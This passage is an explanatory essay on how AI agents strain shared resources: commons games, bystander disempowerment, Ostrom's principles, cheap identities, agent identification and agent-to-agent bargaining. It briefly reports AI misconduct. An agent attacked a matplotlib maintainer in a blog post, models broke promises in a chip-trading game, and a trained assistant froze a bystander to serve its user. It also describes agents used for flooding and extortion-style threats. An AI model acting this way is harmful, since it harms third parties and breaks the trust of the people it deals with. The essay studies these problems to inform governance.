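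*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that few of the models available in 2024 kept the resource from running out, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catches. The larger commercial models did better.

Later models still fail often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs seven fish a round to survive. When the lake could easily provide this, 52.5% of groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The share rose to 75% when the agents could write their own rules and vote on them, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank, no more than 5% of groups succeeded, with or without rules.

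Letting the models reason longer raised the success rate in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%. But in a different game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often cooperated less than ordinary ones. Together with the mixed results from the two roads, this suggests that better individual reasoning doesn't reliably improve what a group does.

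Roles also helped when Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without letting the agents talk. With ordinary prompting, the resource lasted for 26.5% of the possible rounds on average, compared with 85.2% when the agents used their labels to work out a fair share for each.

### From small games to deployed assistants

If many agents run on the same model and receive the same information, they will choose with the same probabilities, and nothing makes those probabilities match the available capacity. This argument against identical agents doesn't depend on any particular game, so it should apply to booking agents as much as to simulated drivers.

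Correlation between agents' choices also matters more as the group grows. With 10,000 agents and 6,000 places, independent choices would leave attendance within about 50 of the target on a typical night, less than 1% of the group. With a correlation of 0.1, the typical error would be about 1,550, still roughly 15% of the group. None of these experiments had more than 50 agents, while a popular assistant may have millions of users.

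How closely real agents crowd together is much harder to predict, because small details of the prompt had large effects. In the server experiment, changing only the layout of the status report raised the share of Haiku agents that tried the recovered server from 1% to 99%. The researchers also got different response rates from identical prompts on different dates. The 95-minute commute is therefore specific to one model and one message, and would be a poor forecast of how navigation assistants will affect traffic.

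Real users also give their assistants different budgets, tastes and deadlines, which should spread out the assistants' choices but may not do so enough. The simulated drivers had different travel histories, and their prompts described different attitudes to lost time, yet almost all chose the same road.

Timing probably matters more. In the games, everyone chooses at once, whereas agents booking restaurant tables over a day can see which tables are taken and choose others. The games are a better model of a clinic that releases its appointments at eight o'clock, or of thousands of agents all scheduling a task for the cheapest hour of the night. Even then, crowding may be harmless if there is enough time or capacity. In the server experiment, Haiku's tendency to choose server A did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the group had another round to finish. Engineers already handle a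 similar problem by making programs wait a random time before retrying a failed request.

### A bystander's loss of control

A single assistant can also cause an externality. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander, someone who is affected by an assistant's work but isn't its user and didn't consent.

They measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how much the bystander's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the bystander's next few actions and the state that follows them:

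*E* = *I*(*A*₀, *A*₁, *A*₂; *S*₃ | *S*₀).

Here *S*₀ is the current state, *A*₀ to *A*₂ are the bystander's next three actions, and *S*₃ is the state after them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Empowerment is 2 bits if four equally likely action sequences lead to four different places, and 0 if all four lead to the same place because a box is in the way. Calculating empowerment doesn't require knowing what the bystander wants.

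In the experiment, a simulated user and bystander each walked towards changing goals on a 5 × 5 grid, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. The assistant was a program that learned by trial and error, not a language model. The researchers trained it either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

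| What the assistant could do | Disempowered when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowered when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The effect occurred with both objectives. When the bystander came near the user, the goal-inferring assistant often froze it for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements interfered with the assistant's goal. The other assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's future options already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Greater ability therefore did much more harm with the goal-inferring objective, although both objectives were meant only to help the user.

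The percentages combine two kinds of harm. In some layouts, the assistant blocked the bystander's way. In another, a box had trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, even though the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant. The table also counts small and large losses equally. It is better evidence that an assistant can harm one person by serving another than of how often a real assistant would do so.

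Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They examined 106 layouts in which an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The objective weighted both people equally, and it is not obvious whether a paying user should count for more. The assistant also had to know which actions were open to the bystander. That is feasible for one simulated walker on a small grid, but much harder when an assistant is booking a clinic appointment that many other people might want.

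## Rules for shared resources: Ostrom's principles applied to agents

An AI assistant that books a clinic appointment leaves one fewer for other patients who need one. Social scientists studied this kind of problem long before AI agents existed, mostly in pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. They disagreed about whether the users of a shared resource could protect it themselves.

### Hardin's pasture and the fishers of Alanya

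In a 1968 article in *Science*, Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it by each adding more animals. Suppose ten herders use the pasture. An extra cow earns its owner £10 but eats grass worth £20, a loss that all ten share equally. The owner gains £10 and loses £2, so he adds the cow, although the group is £10 worse off. If all ten do the same, each gains £10 and loses £20.

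Many people inferred that only a government or private owners could save a shared resource. Elinor Ostrom, an American political economist who later won the Nobel prize in economics for this work, rejected both prescriptions as too sweeping in *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990). She pointed out that Hardin's herders cannot change the rules they start with. Real herders can often meet, agree on a limit and punish anyone who exceeds it.

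Hardin's pasture has open access, meaning nobody can keep anyone out, whereas a governed commons belongs to a group that decides who may use it and how much they may take. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI collectively, starts from this distinction.

About 100 fishers work the coastal waters at Alanya, in Turkey. In the early 1970s they competed for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative began testing rules, and after more than ten years they had a system that worked. Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence and every usable site. The sites are spaced so that one net doesn't block the fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting sites. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, because the fish migrate in one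 direction and then return. This gives everyone an equal chance at the best sites.

The rotation also makes cheating easy to detect. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site arrives early and sees any intruder. The others take that fisher's side because they want their own turns protected. There have been few breaches, and the fishers have settled them at the local coffeehouse. Kaivanto (2018) shows mathematically that such a lottery enforces itself if the sites have similar yields. Each fisher then does best by working the site they drew, as long as the others do the same.

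### Ostrom's eight principles

Alanya's system was fairly new when Ostrom wrote about it. To find out what makes such arrangements last, Ostrom (1990) compared commons that had survived from 100 to more than 1,000 years. Their detailed rules differed, but she found that they all shared seven features and that the larger ones had an eighth.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Buying land in the Swiss village of Törbel gave an outsider no right to its pasture |
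| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Spanish farmers with a reservoir auction water, while those without one take turns |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | The farmer next in line for water watches the one whose turn is ending |
| 5. Penalties start low and increase | A Japanese villager might owe the guard some sake for a small offence, but risked banishment for the worst |
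| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's farmers take quarrels over water to a weekly tribunal |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | Swiss authorities accept the villages' associations as legitimate |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers | Philippine irrigation societies run their own canals and jointly maintain a dam |

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim every principle was necessary. She chose these cases because they had lasted, though she also examined failures, where most of the principles were missing or weak. In 2009 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed about 100 later studies and found that two thirds supported the principles.

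### An inbox, a comment docket and a code repository

Ostrom's principles fit an email inbox poorly. A fisher who overfishes at Alanya will catch less next year, but a stranger who sends a thousand sales emails loses little when the recipient stops reading them. The senders don't know each other and have no reason to agree on limits. The inbox's owner can set the rules alone, for instance by accepting mail only from known addresses. This protects the owner's time but would also block a job offer from someone new.

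A public comment docket, in which an American government agency collects views on a proposed rule, is deliberately open to everyone. The agency can't limit comments to a chosen group without defeating the docket's purpose, and it would be hard to justify banning a citizen for sending poor ones. Unlike an inbox's owner, the agency can answer 10,000 identical letters with a single response, because it is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes. AI agents make this harder, since they can word the same argument in 10,000 different ways.

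A code repository, where a project keeps its software and receives proposed changes, fits Ostrom's principles much better. The maintainers write the rules and can adapt them, as LLVM did when it required contributors to understand AI-written code before submitting it. Regular contributors benefit from the software and may become maintainers. Reviewers see bad submissions as they work, so the project doesn't need separate monitors. They can begin with a comment, then close the submission, and finally block the account. The project's rules operate within those of the hosting site, similar to the layers of rules Ostrom found in larger commons.

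Even so, people in most of the villages had a shared past and expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so a bad reputation did lasting harm. A repository lacks those ties. *Governance by Design* (2026) maps Ostrom's principles onto societies of AI agents and finds that they cover only half of the 16 functions in its framework, and none of those concerned with maintaining shared values. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, published a 2025 essay calling for a "social contract" of behavioural norms for agents that interact. Such norms would help with well-behaved agents, but a person who wants to flood a repository can run an agent that doesn't follow them.

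### Cheap identities

Boundaries, monitoring and gradual penalties all depend on telling users apart. In Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred each citizen from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed in winter. The herders counted the cows and knew whose they were. On a website, one person can open an account in a minute, and an AI agent can open hundreds.

Japanese villages gave rights to each household regardless of its size, so a large family could have gained by declaring itself two households. To prevent this, the villages required families to get permission before splitting. The same trick is faster online, where one person poses as many people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

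Light penalties for first offences are easy to exploit when one person can easily create many accounts. If a site gives a warning for the first offence and a ban for the second, a person with one account can break the rules once and still take part, while someone with 1,000 accounts can break them 1,000 times and receive only warnings. The site could ban people at the first offence, but it would then also exclude people who made an honest mistake.

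Friedman and Resnick worked out the harm this causes in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999, published in a journal in 2001). In their model, a large population is paired at random in every round. If both partners cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before, and new players replace some of the old ones after each round.

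If names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates, because others will refuse to cooperate in the next round with a player who has just cheated. But if new names are free, a cheat can come back looking like a newcomer. The players can still maintain cooperation by having newcomers cooperate with established players, who often cheat them. Changing names is then no longer worthwhile, but honest newcomers suffer too.

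Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than this if the population is large and a few players are malicious or make mistakes. If a fraction *α* of the players leaves each round, the best average payoff is approximately

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*).

When a tenth of players leave each round, the average falls from 1 to 0.95, and when a fifth leave, it falls to 0.89. In the model, a player who pays dues can recover some of the loss later by treating other newcomers the same way, but someone who needs to contact a benefits office only once can't.

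Their real-life example is an online support group for parents of premature babies. After a girl who said she was 15 had deceived the group for months, members agreed to prove to a coordinator that they were parents. The suspicious atmosphere put some newcomers off.

Charging a fee for each new name would remove the need to mistreat newcomers, but no single fee works for both rich and poor players. Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average, so honest play is worth 10 to each, and cheating once brings an extra 1. If rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do, the fee has to be at least 100 to stop them from cheating and then buying a new name, but no poor player would pay 100 to gain 10.

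### Six tools for one overloaded service

A hypothetical advice service can handle 1,000 requests a day. It receives 3,000, with one each from 1,200 people and 100 each from 18 bulk senders who use AI agents. Each bulk request is worth 50p to its sender.

A £2 fee stops the bulk senders, since they would lose £1.50 on every request. If it also stops 200 of the 1,200 individuals, the service gets exactly as many requests as it can handle. Some of those 200 don't need much help, but others need it badly and don't have £2. The fee also stops working once each bulk request is worth more than £2 to the sender.

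The service could instead take a £10 deposit and return it unless staff judge the request frivolous. If staff rejected 90% of the bulk requests, each would cost its sender £9 on average. Someone with an honest question and a 2% chance of an unfair rejection would lose 20p on average, so a deposit is much cheaper than the fee for most people. However, people need £10 up front, and the service has to judge fairly even though it gains by keeping the money. Friedman and Resnick note that a simple fee doesn't need an authority to make such judgements.

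A quota of one request per person reduces the total to 1,218 requests, which is still slightly too many. But if the service can count accounts but not people, each bulk sender can open another 99 accounts and bring the total back to 3,000.

With an ordinary queue, the backlog grows by 2,000 requests a day. After 30 days, 60,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes 60 days to reach the front. The wait discourages people who need an answer soon, but an agent can keep sending requests while its earlier ones are pending. The service could instead answer one request from every sender before answering anybody's second. The bulk senders would then get at most 18 of each day's 1,000 places, but only if the service could recognise them.

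Adding capacity doesn't exclude anyone, but if the service hired enough staff to handle 3,000 requests, the bulk senders could double their output and raise the total to 4,800. With a working quota, the service would need only 22% more capacity to answer everyone.

Liability makes senders pay for the harm they cause. If a frivolous request wastes £5 of staff time and the service can trace one in ten such requests to the sender, it has to charge £50 for each one it traces so that senders pay an average of £5 per request. Senders must also be able to pay, and the first ticket brokers penalised under the BOTS Act could pay only a fraction of what they owed.

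| Tool | Who it shuts out | How people with agents get round it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | People with little money or no bank card | Send only requests worth more than the fee, or use stolen cards | A cheap way to collect small payments |
| Refundable deposit | People without spare cash, even if they would get it back | Make bad requests look serious | Fair, quick judgements about each request |
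| Quota per person | People with several genuine requests | Open more accounts or borrow other people's | One identity per person |
| Queue | People who can't wait | Join early and often | Enough capacity to stop the backlog growing, and identities if senders take turns |
| Added capacity | Nobody directly, but somebody has to pay | Send more | Money, staff and a limit on total demand |
| Liability | Cautious people who fear an expensive mistake | Hide, or act from abroad or without assets | A traceable sender and a working court |

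Unlike quotas and liability, fees and deposits work on anonymous senders. A combination would probably suit this service best, such as one free request a day for each identified person, a deposit for any more, and in-person applications for people without identification.

Payment systems for agents already exist. In August 2026 Cloudflare, the company behind pay-per-crawl, announced wallets that let agents pay for what they access, with identification optional. According to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026), this extends paid access from automated crawlers to any caller and any online resource.

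### How websites recognise agents

A website's operator may want to know which company's software sent a request, who is responsible for the request, or whether the same person has already had a turn. Answering each question requires a different kind of identification.

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a way for websites to verify which company a bot belongs to. The company holds a private digital key and publishes a matching public key on its website. Its bot signs each request with the private key, and the receiving site uses the public key to check the signature. A bot that falsely claims to belong to the company can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

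The signature doesn't reveal which user the bot is working for. Suppose a million people use the same assistant and one of them sends 10,000 requests. A site that can recognise only the assistant must block all million users or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how an intermediary hides the user from the server in this way. One solution is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent (Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). A banned user could still open a second account with the assistant's provider, so the ban's effectiveness depends on that provider's checks.

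These systems were still taking shape in late 2026. In June, Montti (2026) reported in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and several browser makers had backed PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents. In November, a new coalition that hadn't named its members was taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), one of the main internet standards bodies. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names six other organisations working on AI standards, but finds less duplication between the IETF and W3C, the web's standards body, than people might expect.

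Signing is also voluntary. Perplexity declined to label its shopping agent's traffic because Amazon could have used the label to block the agent. Sites can encourage signing by giving unsigned visitors slower service or lower limits, but that is another way of penalizing visitors for being unknown.

### Agent IDs linked to a responsible person

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 essay, suggests a universal ID system for agents, similar to the addresses computers use on the internet. The system would also need a record of who owns each agent, so that a person could be held answerable. An agent's ID could then work like a car's number plate, which lets a witness report a dangerous driver without knowing the driver's name.

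An agent ID would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, because he had no way to find out who was running the agent. He could have complained to a registry, which could have warned the owner or revealed the owner's name to a court.

An ID also makes quotas possible if the limit applies to the owner. Limiting each agent would achieve little, because one person can start a thousand of them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that agents which look independent really are. It mentions three possible ways to distinguish them: identifying the model, having the operator vouch for the agent, and requiring collateral. Identifying the model would not be enough, since millions of people may use the same one. Collateral works like the deposit and has the same drawback for people with little money.

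Anyone with a suitable computer can run an unregistered agent on a freely available model, so a registry can't cover every agent. A site could still require an ID for actions that take up someone's time, such as filing a complaint.

### Personhood credentials

A service can give everyone an equal share without knowing their names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to connect what that person does on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

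For example, a government could offer a credential to everybody with a tax number. When Maria uses hers on the advice service, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential without showing which one. The service receives a code that stays the same on every visit, so it can enforce a quota or a ban. Another site receives a different code and can't link the two. According to Adler and colleagues, the scheme relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break the best cryptography.

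The idea is older than today's AI agents. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers that use blind signatures. They compare the technique to putting a letter and a sheet of carbon paper in an envelope. The issuer checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the issuer never reads. Ford and Strauss likewise argued that the trouble comes from disposable identities rather than from anonymity. They suggested giving each person one online identity at "pseudonym parties", which people would attend in person.

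A personhood credential doesn't prove that a person typed the request, because Maria could let her agent use it. This hardly matters for a quota, because the 18 bulk senders would get 18 requests a day between them whether or not they wrote them by hand. It matters more for a dating site or a forum whose operators want to know whether members are talking to people.

The proposal had not become a general standard by 2026, but related systems exist. Adler and colleagues cite the Person Credential in British Columbia, Canada, as a particularly relevant example.

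### Privacy, exclusion and resale

The main privacy worry is that an identity system introduced to stop flooding will record what everybody does online. This is a strong objection to a register of agents and their owners, because somebody could steal it or a government could misuse it. It is weaker against personhood credentials, because the issuer never sees where people use them. But Friedman and Resnick warn that an issuer could watch for a new identifier that appears just after someone requests one, and guess that it belongs to that person. Users can prevent this by waiting a random length of time before using a new identifier.

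Adler and colleagues also argue that if institutions can't limit automated abuse without invading privacy, they may start demanding legal names for everything, which may be worse than using credentials. That risk is a good reason to prefer credentials to passports, but not to require credentials where a fee or extra staff would be enough.

Any credential will exclude some people, such as a refugee without documents or an old man without a smartphone. Having several issuers helps, because someone the government refuses might qualify through a charity or a community group. One person may then get several credentials. With five issuers, a bulk sender could make five requests a day instead of one, which is still far fewer than 100. Having several issuers also makes it harder for any one of them to shut a person out of much of the internet.

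A person can also sell a credential. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of systems that try to give each person one identity, warns that bad actors could buy verified identities in bulk. In the advice service, one extra request a day would be worth about £180 a year to a bulk sender, who could therefore profit from buying a credential for £20. The service could reduce that profit by banning credentials caught sending frivolous requests. But the ban would also stop the seller, who may have sold the credential out of desperation, from asking for advice.

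The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, objects to the loss of privacy and also argues that automated access to public information is one of the main benefits of an open internet (Noble, 2026, *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*). Journalists, researchers and watchdogs use it to report the news and find security flaws. If a shop can recognise a researcher's program, it can block the program to avoid scrutiny.

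Anonymous credentials answer part of this objection because they let a site limit how many pages a visitor loads without learning who the visitor is. But a site that is free to demand a credential can also refuse everyone who uses automated tools, including those who would have stayed within the limit. Preventing this requires a rule about when a site may refuse visitors, and Ostrom's third principle suggests that the people who depend on access should help write it.

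## Agents that bargain with each other over spillover costs

A fee or a quota applies the same rule to everyone, even though people differ in how much they want to do something and in how much it bothers others. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people affected can sometimes do better by making a deal. Such deals are rare because arranging them takes so much effort. AI agents could do most of that work, so cheap agents might help people negotiate over spillover costs as well as make those costs easier to impose.

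### Coase's argument

Suppose a late-night party is worth 80 to the host and costs each of ten neighbours 10 in lost sleep. It does 20 more harm than good. If the host has the right to make noise, the neighbours could offer 9 each for a quiet night. The host would receive 90 for giving up something worth 80, and each neighbour would pay 9 to avoid losing 10.

If the neighbours have a right to quiet instead, the host would need to pay them at least 100 for permission, which is more than the party is worth, so the party still doesn't happen. The table adds a second party, worth 150 to its host.

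| | Party worth 80 | Party worth 150 |
|---|---|---|
| **Host has the right to make noise** | Neighbours pay the host, no party | Party, no payment |
| **Neighbours have the right to quiet** | No party, no payment | Host pays the neighbours, party |

The right determines who pays, but the party happens only if it is worth more than the 100 it costs. This is the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) gives a version in which rational people will reach the best use of resources by themselves if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs.

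Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, reaching an agreement and enforcing it. If the host and ten neighbours each spend time worth 5 on the talks, they spend 55 to save 20, so nobody negotiates and the party goes ahead. If agents can hold the same talks for 0.1 per person, the total is 1.1 and the neighbours can sleep. Obadia (2026), in a plan for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs.

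### What Krier expects agents to negotiate

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Krier, states the optimistic case most fully. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent with information about their preferences, for example that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.

In one of Krier's examples, a parent's agent sets a price for diesel fumes on the street because the child has asthma. A delivery truck's agent then compares that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to clear the way. A ban on trucks, by contrast, would treat essential and frivolous trips alike. Krier also describes a part of London that closed its roads to through traffic at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. With agents, a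 taxi driver could pay to cut through.

He expects agents to help large groups most. Ten thousand people who live near a factory rarely organise, because each loses too little to justify the effort. Their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting more pollution.

Krier would still have the state define property rights, run the courts and enforce the agents' contracts. People would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of payments. He also leaves catastrophic harms to the law, because someone who intends to release a pathogen is "not a market participant to be bargained with".

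### Gains and warnings in "The Coasean Singularity?"

Shahidi and colleagues write mainly about buying, hiring and renting, but their argument depends on the same fall in transaction costs. People will want agents so they can make better decisions, or make similar ones with much less effort. The first users will probably be in markets where people already hire intermediaries, such as housing and recruitment.

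An agent can compare every offer and doesn't tire of haggling. It could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Agents could also make it safer to ask awkward questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave in case the employer infers that they plan to have a child. If Shahidi and colleagues are right, both sides could agree in advance that every applicant's agent will ask every legally permitted question, so that asking reveals nothing.

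However, they warn that the result may be inefficient even if each person is right to use an agent. Employers get overloaded when applying takes little effort, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare, for instance by advertising a low price and adding compulsory extras later. Many economists once expected the internet to remove price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

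Agents may also need to hide what their users want. A seller who learns that a buyer would pay £500 has little reason to accept £300, which is why Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously. But a deal over noise or fumes depends on people revealing how much they care.

Rothschild adds in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that large platforms could restrict communication between agents to stop customers from leaving. The platforms would then keep a disproportionate share of the gain from cheaper deals.

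### Equal budgets for agents

When agents bargain over noise, people with more money can outbid others for quiet. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose markets in which each user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. They fear that an agent economy closely connected to the ordinary one will otherwise emerge by accident. Trading algorithms helped cause a sudden stock market collapse in 2010, and a similar failure among agents could spread to the ordinary economy. A separate currency might help contain it.

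In one example, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way and receives payment from the other in a special currency, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

The proposal builds on an auction described by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which is meant to pass an "envy test". Suppose Ben and Chloe each have 100 credits. Ben gets a beach flat for 70, and Chloe gets an early clinic appointment for 60. The result passes if Ben prefers the flat and his remaining 30 credits to Chloe's appointment and her remaining 40 credits, and Chloe prefers her share to his.

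Equal budgets make a bid a better measure of how much someone wants a thing, because wealth no longer affects it. But if credits can be sold for cash, people who are short of money will sell them, and the old inequality will return. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the need to regulate exchange between the currencies. They also note that a better agent may bid more skilfully with the same budget, and that the auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to take part.

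### Who holds the right at the outset

Before the host and the neighbours can bargain, they need to know whether the host has the right to make noise. Krier calls this a collective choice that agents cannot make. He would start from the rights courts have already established and change them through democratic politics.

Who holds the right at the start can affect the outcome as well as who pays, because people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to obtain it. Economists call this the endowment effect. Suppose each of ten neighbours would pay only 7 for a quiet night but would want 12 to give one up. If the host has the right, the neighbours offer at most 70 to stop a party worth 80 to the host, so it goes ahead. If the neighbours have the right, they demand 120 and it doesn't. Krier accepts this, and adds that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because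 he needs the cash.

Bargaining works less well when nobody has defined who holds the right. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reviews work by Scheid and colleagues on pairs of agents that learn by trial and error what their actions are worth. Without property rights, the pair may never reach the best joint outcome, but suitable payments between them can restore a result like Coase's. Before agents could bargain over unwanted email, somebody would have to decide whether strangers have a right to email you or you have a right not to hear from them.

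### When people misstate what a deal is worth

Negotiation can fail even if it is free, because only the host knows how much the party is worth to them. Suppose the ten neighbours act as one, and each side knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The host has a reason to exaggerate how good the party will be, and the neighbours have a reason to play down how much they mind.

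In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile deal in such a situation unless an outsider puts in money. The best procedure completes only deals that gain at least 25. It captures 84% of the possible gains on average but misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, including the deal to stop the party, which would gain only 20.

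Faster agents don't solve this problem, because users still have an incentive to mislead. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that let agents share preferences without exposing the personal data behind them, but a user could still tell the agent to exaggerate those preferences.

Agents with incompatible instructions can also miss a deal that would suit both sides. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. A person might notice the problem and try again, but agents that follow fixed rules would fail the same way every time.

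### Holdouts and free riders

If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the host of the party worth 150 needs permission from all ten. Once nine have accepted 10 each, the tenth can demand up to 60. If two neighbours each insist on 40 and the other eight accept 10, the total is 160, which is more than the party is worth, so the deal fails.

Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to deal with such holdouts. Each member privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone receives the same price, he argues, exaggerating doesn't increase anyone's payment and only risks losing the deal.

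A common price works less well when people's losses differ. Suppose nine neighbours would each accept 10 to put up with a party, but the tenth, a surgeon who operates in the morning, needs 40. The total is 130, so the party is still worth having. Sharing 130 equally gives the surgeon only 13, while paying everyone 40 would cost 400. Paying the surgeon more would work, but it would give every neighbour a reason to exaggerate their loss.

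Krier would also tax people on the prices they name. Someone who claims that only £10 million would make them accept a new building would pay tax as if their home were worth that much. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge people who sincerely love their home. At 1% a year, a widow who honestly named £1 million as her lowest price would pay £10,000 a year. Krier would also make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose by it, such as those who would have rented the new flats. Someone would have to impose the tax and collect the compensation, so these remedies are closer to regulation than to a private deal.

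If the host has the right to make noise, the neighbours face the opposite problem, because each would rather let the others pay. Nine payments of 9 come to 81, which is enough to stop the party worth 80, but if two neighbours hold back, the offer is only 72. An agent could prevent free riding by promising to pay only if all ten do, but this becomes impractical as the group grows. If each person is 99% likely to agree, independently of the rest, ten people will all agree 90% of the time, 100 people 37% of the time, and 1,000 people almost never.

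*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how firms harm each other by replacing workers with AI. The replaced workers spend less, so every firm's sales fall. Suppose there are ten firms, and replacing one worker saves a firm 6 but reduces total sales by 10. The firm bears only 1 of that loss, so it gains 5 while the ten firms together lose 4. Because each firm has this incentive, all ten automate too much.

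In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, an agreement among eight of ten firms removes about three quarters of the members' excess automation but has no effect on the other two firms. Even if negotiating were free, some firms would stay out. Each member would gain by breaking the agreement, and the others couldn't see how much it had automated or easily reverse the damage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing automation instead. An enforceable contract would weaken their argument that members would break the agreement, but a firm would still prefer to stay out while its rivals automated less.

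### Making agents keep their promises

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcement helps AI agents cooperate. Two copies of the same model played a game on a board of coloured squares. Stepping on a square used up a chip of the same colour, and each player lacked one of the colours, so on many boards they needed each other's chips to finish. They could promise to give each other chips for later moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

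Across six models, 32% of these promises went unfulfilled. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. When the players could first negotiate a contract that software enforced, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Whether contracts helped depended on their form. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with one in a fixed, machine-readable format. With contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted, both finished only 46% of the time. The players seem to have relied too much on these contracts and turned down other trades they still needed.

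The least encouraging results came from boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Without contracts, no model found a deal that left both players better off than they would have been alone. Machine-readable contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but didn't significantly help the stronger one. In Coase's terms, the stronger player already has the right and needs a reason to trade. The models tested were not the most capable available in 2026, so newer ones may find better deals.

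### Paying people not to act

The neighbours would pay up to 100 to stop the party, which is worth 80 to the host. They would pay just as much to stop a party the host never wanted to hold, if they believed it would happen. Someone who doesn't want to hold a party could therefore announce one every week and collect money for cancelling it.

AI agents make it easier to demand money from many people in exchange for not burdening them, and they make the threat more believable. Someone could tell 500 companies that each will receive a hundred long complaints unless it pays £50. An agent could write the complaints for almost nothing, so the companies would have good reason to believe the threat. Laws against blackmail cover some such threats, but a threat to do something legal can look much like an honest offer.

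Giving the neighbours a right to quiet stops people from announcing fake parties, but anyone within earshot can then falsely claim to be a light sleeper and ask for compensation. If agents make these claims effortless, the host may receive hundreds of them, much as a court receives applications written by chatbots.

Requiring evidence would help. A host who has paid a deposit to a band is more likely to be sincere, and a neighbour who has bought earplugs is more likely to be losing sleep. But evidence takes effort or money to produce. A commenter on Krier's essay similarly argued that some transaction costs are useful because they show what people really want.

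### Unequal agents

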